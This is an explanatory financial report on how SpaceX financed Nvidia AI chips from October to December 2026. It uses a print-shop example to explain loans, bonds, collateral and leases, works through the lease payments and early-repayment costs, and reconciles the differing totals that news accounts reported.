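# SpaceX's $40 billion borrowing to buy Nvidia AI chips, October to December 2026

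## SpaceX's AI business and the ways companies borrow to buy chips

SpaceX is the rocket, satellite and artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded and runs. In October 2026 it was seeking $40 billion to buy AI chips from Nvidia. Banks were to lend about $10 billion, and the rest was to be investment-grade debt, which rating agencies judge fairly safe, according to KSL's *SpaceX seeks $40 billion financing led by Apollo to buy Nvidia chips*, a Reuters story about a Financial Times report of 6 October. By 4 December SpaceX had instead signed a lease on up to $51.3 billion of chips and related equipment. An entity managed by an affiliate of the investment firm Apollo will own the equipment. *SpaceX signs to rent up to $51.3 billion of GPUs* (2026), from the markets newsletter Second Order by TKN, reports these terms from SpaceX's filing of that day. Investors are putting up most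 of the money. On 20 November Apollo and the bank Goldman Sachs priced about $44 billion of notes, a form of debt that investors can buy, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo, Goldman Sachs Price Approximately $44 Billion in SpaceX GPU Notes* (2026).

### From rockets to data centres

Musk started SpaceX's AI business as a separate company, xAI, which develops the Grok language models. xAI bought the social network X, formerly Twitter, in March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a version of the prospectus for its stock listing. Because the companies were under common control, SpaceX recast its past accounts to include the businesses it had taken over, so its 2025 figures include an AI business it did not buy until 2026.

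SpaceX acquired Colossus, a complex of data centres in the Memphis area, along with xAI. xAI got the first large cluster there running in 2024, in 122 days, by converting an existing factory, according to *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). By July 2026, Colossus and its extension, Colossus II, covered roughly 2 million square feet and had about 1 gigawatt of computing power, around the output of a large nuclear reactor. SpaceX planned to fill them eventually with a million GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most of the computation for training and running AI models). Musk said in September that Colossus II might more than double its number of Nvidia chips by December, and that SpaceX would build its data centres with Nvidia hardware only, KSL reported.

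In its prospectus, SpaceX argues that owning its computers lets it train models faster and at lower cost, without waiting on outside suppliers. SpaceX had an interest in making this case because it was selling shares, and Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that Grok had so far trailed the models of Anthropic and OpenAI in both revenue and capability. SpaceX also sells computing capacity. According to a prospectus passage that Willison (2026) quotes, it was training Grok 5 at Colossus II while selling other capacity in the same complex to outside customers. The first customer it named was Anthropic, and it soon named Google as another.

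SpaceX reports its results in three segments. Connectivity is mainly Starlink, the satellite internet service. Space covers rocket launches and related work. Super Intelligence, which the prospectus called the AI segment, sells computing capacity, the Grok models and the Cursor coding tool. The 2025 figures below combine Quiroz-Gutierrez's account with the operating results in SpaceX's *Information Leaflet* (2026), a summary for British investors.

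| Segment | Revenue, 2025 | Operating result, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | $11.4 billion | $4.4 billion profit |
| Space | $4.1 billion | $0.7 billion loss |
| AI (now Super Intelligence) | $3.2 billion | about $6.4 billion loss |

In 2025 the AI business brought in about a sixth of SpaceX's revenue and lost more than Starlink made. In the quarter that ended in September 2026, the Super Intelligence segment took in $7.56 billion, up from $813 million a year earlier. That was about 52% of SpaceX's revenue, according to Second Order by TKN's reading of the quarterly report. These figures don't show whether the segment made a profit.

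SpaceX went public in June 2026, between the merger and the search for $40 billion. It offered 555,555,555 shares at $135 each, a base offering of $75 billion according to Marex, the broker handling the sale to small investors in Britain. The banks could also buy up to 83,333,333 more shares at the same price, which would bring the total to $86.25 billion. Reuters later put the listing at a record $86 billion, which is consistent with the banks buying all the extra shares. The listing valued the company at about $1.8 trillion. SpaceX also sold bonds that month.

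SpaceX needed $40 billion more by October, despite having raised $86 billion in the largest stock listing ever, because it was spending so quickly. Its finance chief, Bret Johnsen, expected capital expenditure (spending on long-lived things such as buildings and equipment) of $35 billion to $40 billion in the fourth quarter alone, according to The Express Tribune's *SpaceX enters $40 billion deal with Apollo for AI chip financing* (2026). At that rate, the listing proceeds would last a little over two quarters, and Starlink's operating profit for all of 2025 would cover less than two weeks. Hoffman (2026), in *SpaceX looks to $40 billion debt raise to buy chips*, calls SpaceX "the in-betweener in the AI capex wars", stuck between mature companies like Google and Meta and startups like OpenAI and Anthropic. That seems right, since SpaceX has a profitable business, but one that generates far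 less cash than search and social media advertising.

### A loan for a printing press

Suppose a print shop with almost no cash wants a press that costs $1 million. It could sell part of the business to a new co-owner, as SpaceX did on a much larger scale in June, and owe that person no fixed payment. Or it could borrow the full $1 million for five years at 6% a year and repay $200,000 of the principal, the sum borrowed, at the end of each year. Interest would be $60,000 in the first year and would fall as the shop repaid the debt.

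The shop can take out a loan from one or more banks, or it can issue bonds, which divide the debt into pieces that investors can trade. "Notes" means much the same thing as bonds. With many bonds, the borrower pays only interest until the last day, when it also repays the whole principal. For now, we'll assume the shop borrowed its $1 million this way.

The yield on a bond is the yearly return to someone who buys it at today's price. An investor who pays the full $1 million at the start and collects $60,000 a year earns 6%. If the shop then loses its biggest customer, investors might pay no more than $980,000 for the bonds with one year to go. A buyer at that price is due $1,060,000 a year later, a yield of about 8.2%. The shop owes the same amount as before, but the lower price means a higher yield. To borrow again, the shop would have to offer something like 8.2%.

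Part of any yield doesn't depend on the borrower. If the US government pays 4% on its five-year bonds, the print shop's original 6% is two percentage points higher. This difference is called the spread, and it is usually given in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, so the shop's spread is 200 basis points. It mostly compensates lenders for the risk that the shop fails to pay, and it costs the shop $20,000 a year on $1 million.

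Few investors examine a borrower's accounts themselves. They rely on rating agencies such as S&P and Moody's, which grade each borrower or particular debt. The most important grades here are BBB- on S&P's scale and Baa3 on Moody's, the lowest that count as investment grade. Many insurers and funds have rules that require investment-grade debt. Debt rated one step lower is called high-yield or "junk", and the borrower must turn to a smaller, more demanding group of lenders, so a slightly lower grade can make borrowing much more expensive.

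So far the lenders have only the shop's promise to repay, which makes the debt unsecured. If the shop fails, they share whatever remains with the paper supplier and the landlord. A secured lender has a claim on a particular asset, the collateral, and can take it and sell it. In the version of the loan with yearly repayments, the shop owes $600,000 after two years. If it fails then and the press sells for $700,000, a lender secured by the press is repaid in full.

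The shop could also lease the press from a company that buys it and rents it out. A lease of a few weeks is ordinary renting. But if the lease lasts for most of the press's working life, and the rent adds up to the purchase price plus interest, it is effectively a loan, and the accounts may show it as one. SpaceX has recorded a lease this way. Pau and Weinberg's *SpaceX Debt Jumped to $23 Billion Last Year* reports, based on a confidential draft of the prospectus, that the company's debt rose from $14 billion to about $23 billion during 2025. Much of the debt came from a lease of chips and other AI equipment for xAI with the investment firm Valor Equity Partners, which SpaceX recorded as $4.5 billion of debt.

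The lessor in a large deal is often a special purpose vehicle, a company created for a single transaction. It owns the press, owes the money, collects the rent and does nothing else. Its lenders can assess one machine and one rental contract without worrying about the founders' other activities. The print shop is the vehicle's customer, so it is not itself the borrower. How much this protects the shop depends on the lease terms. If the shop must pay the rent whatever happens, its obligation is about as firm as a debt.

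SpaceX had used this structure before. In February 2026, a new special purpose vehicle backed by a fund that Valor manages set out to buy $5.4 billion of GPUs and lease them to SpaceX for five years, according to *VCI Asset Holdings 2*, State Street's summary of the transaction. Apollo lent $3.5 billion, about 65% of the price, as first-lien debt, which gives it the first claim on the collateral. The remaining $1.9 billion presumably came from investors who would take losses before Apollo.

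Apollo's money there was private credit, meaning loans that investment firms and insurers arrange directly with a borrower, outside the public bond market and ordinary bank lending. Private lenders can tailor a deal to one borrower, and they usually want a higher return because the loan is harder to resell. *SpaceX Strikes $40B GPU Leasing Deal with Private Credit Players* (Miller, 2026) reports that some of them see the data centre building boom as the investment opportunity of a career. Their enthusiasm reflects the sums involved. Morgan Stanley expects AI infrastructure to need $1.5 trillion of outside financing by 2028, though the Reuters story that gives this estimate also reports that lenders and investors were growing more cautious.

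In SpaceX's $51.3 billion lease, an Apollo affiliate manages the entity that buys the equipment and rents it out. Goldman Sachs, the first bank listed on SpaceX's prospectus, led the financing with Apollo and designed its structure. Nvidia makes the chips. In August it joined Apollo, Goldman Sachs and four other firms in setting up financing platforms meant to raise more than $500 billion for AI projects, so it has an interest in how its customers borrow as well as in what they buy.

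### Why chips make awkward collateral

A secured loan looks less suitable for AI chips than for a printing press, partly because of the size and timing of the bill. A big AI model needs many thousands of chips working together, so a developer cannot sensibly buy a few, see how much they earn and then buy more. It needs billions of dollars at about the time of delivery, before it can use the chips.

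The lender also has to consider resale value. A good press can print for decades, but Nvidia brings out a new generation of AI chips roughly every year, and each one makes older chips less attractive. How quickly the chips lose value is disputed, and the lender's risk depends mostly on the answer. Take the same $1 million loan with the same yearly repayments of $200,000. If the chips lose 20% of their remaining value each year, they are worth $640,000 after two years, just enough to cover the $600,000 still owed. If they lose 40% a year, they are worth $360,000, and a lender who has to seize and sell them is $240,000 short. A down payment only partly solves this. Suppose the buyer puts in 30% of its own money and borrows $700,000, again in five equal repayments. If the chips lose 40% a year, they still cover the loan after one year ($560,000 owed, chips worth $600,000) but not after two ($420,000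 owed, chips worth $360,000).

Chips also earn nothing until they are installed in a building with cooling and a great deal of electricity, and are used by a paying customer or the owner's own AI products. Second Order by TKN points out that SpaceX makes money on new GPUs only once they are running paid work. A delayed power connection can leave expensive chips idle while interest builds up and newer models come onto the market.

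These risks tend to occur together. A company that rents out AI computing is most likely to fail when demand for AI computing is weak. Its lender would then be trying to sell thousands of used chips when they are likely to be worth least, quite possibly alongside other lenders doing the same. A print shop, by contrast, can fail because of a bad landlord or a lost contract while the market for presses stays healthy.

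Lenders can respond to uncertain chip resale prices by shortening the loan, requiring the borrower to put its own cash in first, or relying less on the chips and more on whoever has promised to pay. *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) finds all three in the AI hardware loans and leases that closed in 2026. Equipment loans backed by the borrower itself ran for four and a half to four and three-quarter years, and the borrower's money went in first wherever the terms specified the order. The interest rate depended on which company stood behind the equipment. The source is a commentary newsletter and covers only a handful of deals, but the pattern is what one would expect when lenders cannot count on the resale price.

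## How the deal changed from October to December 2026

SpaceX set out in early October to borrow $40 billion, and eight weeks later it signed a lease on up to $51.3 billion of equipment. The borrowed part grew by only about 9%, and SpaceX has to pay the rest of the increase in cash. Some news accounts missed this because they compared the price of the equipment with the amount borrowed to buy it, which makes the borrowing appear to have grown by more than a quarter. Some also reported the deal as further along than it was. Musk announced the financing as finished more than five weeks before SpaceX signed the lease.

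### From early talks to a commitment letter

SpaceX was still in early talks when the Financial Times reported its plan for bank loans and investment-grade debt on 6 October. Press reports said that Apollo would lead the financing, that Pimco, a large bond investment firm, was interested, and that the parties expected to close in 2027. Several of these details later changed.

On Saturday 24 October, SpaceX and an entity managed by Apollo signed a binding commitment letter. SpaceX disclosed it on the Monday morning in an 8-K, the form US-listed companies use to report important events. The letter provided for a master lease, a single contract that sets the terms for a series of smaller leases, according to secwatch.observer's *SpaceX commits to ~$40B GPU finance lease with Apollo-managed entity* (2026). Each batch of equipment would have its own lease schedule of five to five and a quarter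 years. SpaceX expected its principal payments to total about $40 billion. It expected to complete the master lease before the end of the year, and the schedules to start in the first half of 2027, as the GPUs reached data centres it chose.

A language model wrote that summary of the filing, so it needs checking against other accounts. A Chinese business news report, 每经网's *SpaceX拟与阿波罗达成约400亿美元GPU设备融资租赁协议* (2026), gives the same letter date, principal and signing deadline. The Reuters story in The Express Tribune gives the same principal and timetable.

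A commitment letter is a financier's promise to provide money on stated terms, made before the lawyers have finished the full contract. A company with such a letter can start preparing for its new equipment, but it won't know its rent if the letter leaves the interest rate open, as SpaceX's did. The lessor was to set a fixed yearly rate later, when it priced the debt. In late October, SpaceX knew roughly how much money it could get but not what the money would cost. That was a weaker position than having a commitment letter suggests, unless the letter also capped the rate, and none of these accounts mentions a cap.

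By 26 October, affiliates of BlackRock, Goldman Sachs Asset Management and the investment firm KKR had committed to provide some of the money, Miller reports. Miller does not list Pimco, although it may still have bought some of the debt later.

### Musk's claim that the debt had "closed"

Musk first made the borrowing public in a post on X on Sunday 25 October, between the signing of the letter and the filing. *Elon Musk says SpaceX has raised $40bn in debt* (Stanciuc, 2026) reproduces the post. Musk wrote that debt markets had almost entirely shut out companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centres. He continued, "SpaceX closed $40B of debt for GPUs, but we're investment grade", and mentioned the company's revenue from Starlink and launches. He predicted that most of the 200 or more neoclouds, companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, would fail or merge,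 and said that SpaceX would not buy any of them.

A financing normally closes when the parties have signed the final contracts and the borrower can draw on the money. By that standard, SpaceX had closed none of the financing as of 25 October. It had not signed the master lease, and its filing the next morning gave the end of the year as the target for doing so. Stanciuc, writing about two hours before the filing came out, notes that Musk did not disclose the interest rate. Musk could not have disclosed it because, according to the filing, the lessor had not yet set one.

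The headings SpaceX used in the two filings support the same reading. It reported the October letter under "Other Events", the form's catch-all item. In December, according to Second Order by TKN, it reported the signed lease under the heading for debts and similar commitments that a company has just taken on, whether or not they appear on its balance sheet.

The deal Musk described was real, though. The letter was binding, large investors had committed money, and the amount and delivery dates in his posts match the filing. He may have meant "closed" in the sales sense, that the other side had agreed. But that wording hid the fact that the financing still depended on pricing the debt and signing the lease. Musk also had a reason to make the deal sound finished. SpaceX competes with the neoclouds in selling computing capacity, and he argued in the post that SpaceX could still raise money when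 they could not. That claim about the neoclouds was too broad. CoreWeave, one of the larger ones, priced a $4.3 billion loan backed by GPUs in early December, according to Second Order by TKN.

Others repeated the error after the filing was public. 24/7 Wall St.'s *SpaceX lands $40 billion GPU lease in the largest AI equipment financing* (2026) relays Sawyer Merritt's claim on X that SpaceX had "entered into" a $40 billion lease. The accompanying article calls the deal the largest GPU financing "ever completed". According to Miller, SpaceX itself called it the largest "committed" GPU financing, which was fair at the time. The previous record was a $36 billion deal that summer for chips leased to Anthropic.

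In a second post, Musk said the money would pay for chips arriving in the first and second quarters of 2027 and would not significantly affect spending in the current quarter. The borrowing is therefore separate from the capital expenditure of up to $40 billion that Johnsen forecast for that quarter. SpaceX had to fund that spending from other sources, presumably including its stock listing. Musk also said that most of the debt was callable, meaning that SpaceX could repay it early.

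### Pricing the notes and signing the lease

Apollo and Goldman Sachs announced on Friday 20 November that they had priced about $44 billion of senior and subordinated notes, with senior noteholders having the first claim on repayment. The money would buy Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin chips and related equipment for SpaceX, according to Reuters' *Apollo, Goldman lead $44 billion SpaceX GPU debt financing* (2026). BlackRock, Goldman Sachs Asset Management and accounts advised by KKR were again the named investors, now as "anchor" buyers, whose early commitments help attract other investors. Apollo and Goldman Sachs had increased the size of the sale, citing strong demand.

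Pricing is when the sellers and investors agree on the amount and the interest rate. It had to happen before the lessor signed the lease, because the lessor would pass its borrowing costs on to SpaceX through the rent. A lessor that guessed the rate and signed first would lose money if investors then demanded a higher one.

SpaceX signed the master lease on Tuesday 1 December and filed the terms on Friday 4 December, after the US stock market closed. If the deal needs a single closing date, 1 December is the best candidate. No rent was due on that date. Rent on each batch starts with its schedule, and SpaceX still expected the first deliveries in 2027.

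The signed deal differed from October's terms in other ways besides size. The interest rate was fixed, at an average of about 8.28%. SpaceX would repay each batch slightly faster, in nineteen quarterly installments rather than twenty. It would also pay 15% of the price of each batch before the lessor bought it, or about $7.7 billion if the lessor buys everything. Second Order by TKN reports that the October filing contained no such payment, and concludes that the lessor wanted more cash sooner. That may be right, since such a payment protects the lenders if the chips lose value quickly. SpaceX may also have wanted more equipment than the noteholders were willing to finance, and offered its own cash to cover the rest. Both explanations could be true, and SpaceX has not given a reason.

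### What happened to the $10 billion of bank loans

The deal included bank loans on 6 October but no longer did by 18 November, and neither SpaceX nor Apollo has publicly explained the change.

SpaceX's October filing gives the $40 billion that SpaceX would owe the lessor, but it doesn't settle how the lessor would raise the money, which could in principle have come partly from banks and partly from bond investors. By mid-November, the plan left no room for a large bank loan. EconoTimes' *Goldman Sachs and Apollo to Lead SpaceX’s Proposed $40.2 Billion Financing* (2026), from 18 November, describes a proposed $40.2 billion sale of asset-backed securities, meaning debt that investors expect to be repaid from particular assets and the payments on them. The sale would have covered the whole principal. Two days later, Apollo and Goldman Sachs priced about $44 billion of notes. The lease left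 $43.6 billion to finance, so a further $10 billion from banks would not have been needed.

Apollo and Goldman Sachs may have replaced the bank loans while they were lining up the large investors in October. This is more likely than strong demand for the notes crowding out the banks, because the proposed notes already covered the full amount before the sellers announced the increase. Miller's report from 26 October names asset managers and no lending banks, which is weak evidence for the October explanation.

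Banks may still have an undisclosed part in the deal. For example, they could have bought some of the notes or lent to investors who did. SpaceX could also have arranged a separate bank loan for other purposes, but nothing in the reports on its October and December filings suggests that it did. It would therefore be wrong to add $10 billion of bank debt to the lease when totalling what SpaceX owes for these chips.

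### Reconciling the totals

Most of the published totals fit together once each has a label. None of them includes interest.

| Total | What it counts | Who gave it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| $40 billion | Bank loans and investment-grade debt under discussion | Financial Times, 6 October |
| $40 billion | "Debt for GPUs" | Musk, 25 October |
| About $40 billion | Principal that SpaceX would repay through its rent | SpaceX's filing, 26 October |
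| $40.2 billion | Proposed size of the notes | EconoTimes, 18 November; original source unclear |
| About $44 billion | Notes sold to investors | Apollo and Goldman Sachs, 20 November |
| $43 billion | Unclear | No traceable origin |
| About $43.6 billion | Financed cost: the part of the equipment's price left after SpaceX's upfront payment | SpaceX's filing, 4 December |
| Up to $51.3 billion | Price of all the equipment | SpaceX's filing, 4 December |

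The $40.2 billion is probably a more exact version of October's "about $40 billion". If so, the notes grew by about $3.8 billion before pricing, and the principal in the lease grew by about $3.6 billion between the two filings. These look like the same increase. Investors agreed to lend more, so the lessor could finance more equipment.

SpaceX's December figures are consistent with each other. Fifteen percent of $51.3 billion is $7.7 billion, which leaves $43.6 billion to finance, close to the $44 billion of notes. The difference could be rounding, or the notes could be slightly larger than the financed cost to cover fees or a cash reserve. The announced figures are too rough to tell which.

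The $43 billion total doesn't match either of SpaceX's filings or the announced size of the notes. It might be $43.6 billion with the decimal dropped, or an interim size as the sale grew from $40.2 billion to $44 billion.

The $44 billion is also part of the $51.3 billion, so adding the two would count most of the money twice. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Secures Up to $51.3 Billion GPU Financing Deal* (2026) could easily lead a reader to make that mistake, because it calls the lease "another large funding channel" and says it exceeds the earlier $44 billion financing. There is little doubt that the notes pay for the leased equipment, since the parties, purpose and delivery dates are the same and the amounts are consistent. The $51.3 billion is a maximum. If the lessor buys less equipment, SpaceX's upfront payment and rent fall in proportion.

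October's $40 billion and December's $51.3 billion are the hardest figures to compare, because the first was debt principal and the second was a price. *SpaceX Signs $51.3 Billion GPU Lease With Apollo* (Faisal, 2026) describes the price as "a quarter larger than first announced", but that comparison works only if the lessor planned in October to finance the full cost of the equipment. This is plausible, since the deal had no upfront payment then. If so, the equipment bill rose by $11.3 billion, or 28%, with noteholders supplying $3.6 billion of the increase and SpaceX the other $7.7 billion.

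If SpaceX had instead always planned to pay 15% of the price in some other way, and October's $40 billion covered the other 85%, the full price would have been about $47 billion and the increase to $51.3 billion only 9%. The equipment bill therefore probably rose by between 9% and 28%. Accounts of the October filing include no equipment price that would narrow the range.

It is also unclear what the extra money is for. SpaceX may have ordered more chips, it may be paying more for each one, or the lease may now cover related equipment that the October letter left out. A chip count would largely settle this, but according to Faisal the December filing doesn't contain one.

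## What SpaceX pays under the lease

The lease sets the same terms for every batch of equipment, so SpaceX's payments on one batch can be scaled up to find the total. The example here uses a batch priced at $1 billion to keep the arithmetic simple. The terms come from Second Order by TKN, which gives the fullest account of the December filing.

### One batch from start to finish

Before the lessor buys the batch, SpaceX pays 15% of the price, or $150 million, as "initial rent", which works like a down payment. The lessor adds $850 million raised from noteholders and pays the suppliers the full $1 billion. The $850 million is the financed cost, and SpaceX repays all of it.

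SpaceX pays the 15% initial rent batch by batch, so it could be using the first chips by the time it makes the last of these payments. Some accounts, such as Faisal's "$7.7 billion before a single chip ships", make the initial rent sound like a single payment.

The lease schedule for the batch begins on delivery and lasts about five years. Each quarter, SpaceX repays one-nineteenth of the financed cost, about $44.7 million, plus interest on the remaining balance. At an interest rate of 8.28% a year, or 2.07% a quarter, the first quarter's interest on the full $850 million is $17.6 million, which brings the total rent to $62.3 million. In the second quarter SpaceX owes $805.3 million, so the interest falls to $16.7 million. The rent keeps falling by about $0.9 million a quarter until SpaceX has repaid everything.

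| Quarter | Owed at the start | Principal repaid | Interest | Total rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $850.0 million | $44.7 million | $17.6 million | $62.3 million |
| 2 | $805.3 million | $44.7 million | $16.7 million | $61.4 million |
| 5 | $671.1 million | $44.7 million | $13.9 million | $58.6 million |
| 10 | $447.4 million | $44.7 million | $9.3 million | $54.0 million |
| 15 | $223.7 million | $44.7 million | $4.6 million | $49.4 million |
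| 19 | $44.7 million | $44.7 million | $0.9 million | $45.7 million |
| All 19 | | $850 million | $176 million | $1,026 million |

The table assumes that SpaceX pays at the end of each quarter, so it borrows each dollar for two and a half years on average. At 8.28% a year, the interest comes to 20.7% of the financed cost, or $176 million. Including the initial rent, SpaceX pays about $1.18 billion in total for $1 billion of equipment.

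The 8.28% is a weighted average, so the rate may vary between batches. It may also vary between senior and subordinated notes, since subordinated noteholders normally want more interest. SpaceX's actual rent on a particular batch could therefore be somewhat above or below these figures.

Once SpaceX has paid all it owes on a batch, it can buy the equipment for a token amount unrelated to its value. Second Order by TKN calls this "ownership paid for in instalments", which is a fair description because in an ordinary lease the user returns the equipment and the lessor bears the risk that nobody wants it. Under this lease, SpaceX would be foolish not to buy the chips, even if they had lost most of their value.

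Apollo's vehicle holds legal title to the equipment, but if SpaceX pays in full, the vehicle has to give it up for next to nothing, whatever its market value. The resale price matters to the lessor mainly if SpaceX stops paying. Faisal's statement that the vehicle owns the collateral "and with it, five years of GPU residual value" is therefore misleading.

SpaceX bears the full gain or loss from changes in the chips' resale price. If the chips lose 20% of their remaining value each year, a $1 billion batch is worth about $328 million after five years. If they lose 40% a year, it is worth about $78 million. Across $51.3 billion of equipment, the difference is nearly $13 billion.

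SpaceX may also be able to use the chips after the rent stops. CoreWeave spreads the cost of its equipment over six years in its accounts, according to Cape Fear Advisors. If SpaceX's chips stay useful for that long, SpaceX will pay only for power, buildings and staff for about a year.

### The full lease

If the lessor buys all $51.3 billion of equipment, SpaceX pays about $7.7 billion of initial rent and the lessor finances the other $43.6 billion. With every batch running, SpaceX repays about $2.3 billion of principal a quarter and at first pays about $0.9 billion of interest, for a total of about $3.2 billion. Second Order by TKN reaches the same estimate.

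The $3.2 billion figure is slightly too high because it is calculated as if all the batches started on the same day. In practice, SpaceX will have repaid a little on the early batches before the last ones arrive. If half the equipment arrived one quarter after the other half, the highest quarterly rent would be about $3.17 billion.

On the simpler assumption of a single start date, SpaceX would pay rent of about $12.5 billion in the first year, $11.7 billion in the second, $11.0 billion in the third and $10.2 billion in the fourth. Three final payments in the fifth year would total $7.2 billion. Faisal reports that analysts also expect $12.5 billion in the first full year.

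These years won't match calendar years. If half the equipment arrives on 1 April 2027 and the other half on 1 July, SpaceX would pay about $7.9 billion of rent in 2027, roughly as much as the initial rent. Some of the initial rent might be due in late 2026, depending on when the lessor places its orders. Including the initial rent, SpaceX could easily need $15 billion in cash for this equipment before the end of 2027.

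Total interest depends on whether SpaceX pays at the start or the end of each quarter. If it pays at the end, interest over the full lease is about $9.0 billion, bringing SpaceX's total payments to about $60.3 billion. If it pays at the start, every installment is due three months sooner, with the first due on the day the equipment arrives. SpaceX then never pays interest on the whole financed cost, and total interest falls by $0.9 billion to about $8.1 billion.

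Under the October terms, SpaceX would pay in advance, according to secwatch.observer and 每经网. Accounts of the December filing don't give the payment timing. The simplest guess is that nothing changed and the lower total applies.

But the number of payments is a reason to prefer the higher total. October's terms had twenty quarterly payments, and December's have nineteen plus the initial rent. The initial rent may have replaced a first payment made in advance. SpaceX would then make its first regular payment three months after delivery and its last three months before the five years are up. This would explain why a lease of "about five years" has only four and three-quarter years of installments. SpaceX would also pay interest on the full $43.6 billion during the first quarter, as in the table.

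Faisal's estimate of roughly $9 billion fits this reading, although it may simply be based on an assumption that payments are made at the end of each quarter. About $9 billion is the better working figure until SpaceX publishes the payment dates, but it could be about 10% too high.

### How the terms changed from October

Under October's letter, SpaceX would have paid no initial rent and repaid one-twentieth of the financed cost each quarter. Miller describes the same formula as 5% of each batch's cost plus a fixed rate on the balance. The letter did not set that rate, so for a fair comparison, the table below applies December's 8.28% to both versions, for the same $1 billion batch. It assumes that October's lessor would have financed the whole price and that SpaceX pays at the end of each quarter in both cases.

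| | October's terms | December's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Initial rent | None reported | $150 million |
| Financed cost | $1 billion | $850 million |
| Principal repaid each quarter | $50 million | $44.7 million |
| Rent in the first quarter | $70.7 million | $62.3 million |
| Total interest | $217 million | $176 million |
| Still owed after two years | $600 million | $492 million |

The initial rent favours the lessor and its noteholders because they have less money at stake from the first day, while SpaceX has to pay before it has any chips to earn the money back. Under October's terms, what SpaceX owed would have stayed close to the chips' value if they lost about 20% a year. December's terms allow the chips to lose about 30% a year before the debt exceeds their value for long.

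Paying $150 million of initial rent saves SpaceX about $31 million of interest over the life of the batch, because it reduces the amount borrowed. Whether that is a good use of cash depends on what else SpaceX could do with it. Faisal notes that SpaceX pays considerably less than 8.28% on its own bonds, so if it can fund the initial rent with that cheaper debt, it pays less interest overall.

The switch from twentieths to nineteenths also favours the lenders, but only slightly. SpaceX has to repay about $115 million more each quarter on the full lease, and the debt's term is three months shorter. The quicker repayment reduces total interest by about $450 million, but a company spending as heavily as SpaceX would probably still rather keep the cash for longer.

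It is harder to say which side the fixed rate favors. October's letter already provided for a fixed rate, but SpaceX now knows what the rate is and is protected if interest rates rise. CoreWeave has no such protection on the $4.3 billion loan it priced in early December, because its rate moves with a benchmark overnight rate and stays three percentage points above it. If SpaceX's lease worked that way, a one-point rise in the benchmark would add about $400 million to its first year's rent. But SpaceX won't benefit if rates fall, unless it can repay early on good terms.

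SpaceX accepted somewhat stricter terms on each batch of equipment, but it can now lease more, up to $51.3 billion, which is presumably what it wanted most. The lenders are better protected on each dollar they lend, but they are also lending more to SpaceX overall.

### Late deliveries and smaller purchases

If Nvidia ships a batch late, the quarterly rent on it starts late too. The initial rent is also delayed if the lessor hasn't bought the batch yet. But Second Order by TKN points out that SpaceX still owes the same total. SpaceX also has to wait longer for chips it may have promised to customers.

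The effect of a delay depends heavily on when it happens. Suppose a shipping problem holds up a $1 billion batch for three months after the lessor has bought it. SpaceX would have $150 million in initial rent tied up without having the equipment. At 8.28% a year, three months without that money would cost about $3 million, which is tolerable. Accounts of the filing don't cover who would pay the noteholders' interest on the other $850 million in the meantime, or whether SpaceX would get its initial rent back if the equipment never arrived.

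A delay at SpaceX's end is much more expensive. According to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, each lease runs from the day the equipment arrives. The rent therefore starts even if the building has no power. One idle batch would cost SpaceX about $62 million in the first quarter, and all the equipment sitting idle would cost about $3.2 billion. Faisal reports that SpaceX owes the rent regardless of the equipment's condition, so it would probably have to keep paying for broken chips.

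SpaceX can limit this risk by timing deliveries to match its construction, if the contract allows it. The first half of 2027 is only an expected start date. Accounts of the filing don't specify how far SpaceX could push deliveries back or whether it would have to pay to do so.

The lessor may also buy less than the full $51.3 billion of equipment. If it bought $40 billion, for instance, SpaceX would pay $6 billion upfront and about $2.5 billion in the first full quarter. But the phrase "up to" doesn't give SpaceX a right to cancel orders for free. Investors have already agreed to buy about $44 billion of notes, and the lessor might need only $34 billion. It could return the surplus to the noteholders, perhaps with compensation, and SpaceX might have to cover the cost.

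### Is the debt "callable"?

In the posts announcing the financing, Musk described the debt as "primarily callable". This suggests that SpaceX could repay early if it became able to borrow more cheaply. The value of that right depends largely on the cost of repaying early, which the posts quoted in EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX Closed $40 Billion in GPU Debt Financing* (2026) didn't mention.

To end a lease schedule early, SpaceX has to pay the outstanding balance plus a make-whole payment, which compensates the lenders for the interest they lose. Some callable bonds, by contrast, let the borrower repay at face value after a certain date. If the borrower's finances improve, it can then replace debt at 8% with debt at 6% and keep the savings.

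The exact formula isn't public, but make-whole payments usually follow a standard method. The borrower pays the present value of all the remaining payments, calculated with a discount rate equal to the yield on government bonds plus a small margin. This is more than the outstanding balance whenever the interest rate on the debt is higher than the discount rate. For SpaceX, the gap between the two rates would probably be large.

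Suppose SpaceX wants to end the lease on the $1 billion batch after two years. It still owes $492 million, and it would pay another $61 million of interest if it kept to the schedule. If government bonds yield 4% and the contract adds half a percentage point, the make-whole payment is about $27 million, so SpaceX would have to pay about $519 million in total.

If SpaceX could borrow the $492 million elsewhere at 6% and repay it on the same schedule, it would save about $17 million of interest but spend $27 million to refinance, for a loss of $10 million. On the full lease, the loss would be about $500 million. Refinancing would save money only if SpaceX could borrow at less than about half a percentage point above the US government's rate, which few companies can do. Waiting for government yields to fall wouldn't help, because the make-whole payment would rise as yields fell.

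Musk's description is therefore accurate in a narrow sense. SpaceX can repay early, which would help if it wanted to sell a batch of chips, move them somewhere the lease doesn't allow, or clear the debt before a merger. But the right to repay early is almost useless for cutting SpaceX's interest bill. It is even less useful if demand for AI computing collapses, because SpaceX would have to pay off the whole balance on chips it no longer needs.

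Two things could support a more generous reading. Musk was writing in October, before the lessor had priced the notes, so he may have had better terms in mind than the final ones. The contract might also drop the make-whole payment near the end of each schedule, as many bonds do, but SpaceX would owe little by then and would have little to gain from refinancing. Musk's word "primarily" also implies that SpaceX can't repay some of the debt early at all, but accounts of the December filing mention no such exception.

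### If SpaceX misses a payment

The master lease contains what Second Order by TKN calls customary events of default, meaning situations where the lessor can treat the contract as broken. In equipment leases, these normally include bankruptcy, serious breaches of the contract, and a missed payment that the user doesn't make up within a short grace period. The lessor can then usually demand everything the user still owes, take back the equipment and sell it.

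If the sale raises less than the user owes, the user normally has to pay the difference. If the chips in the $1 billion batch lost 40% of their value each year, they would sell for $360 million after two years. SpaceX would owe $492 million at that point, so the lessor would pursue it for the remaining $132 million, plus the lessor's costs.

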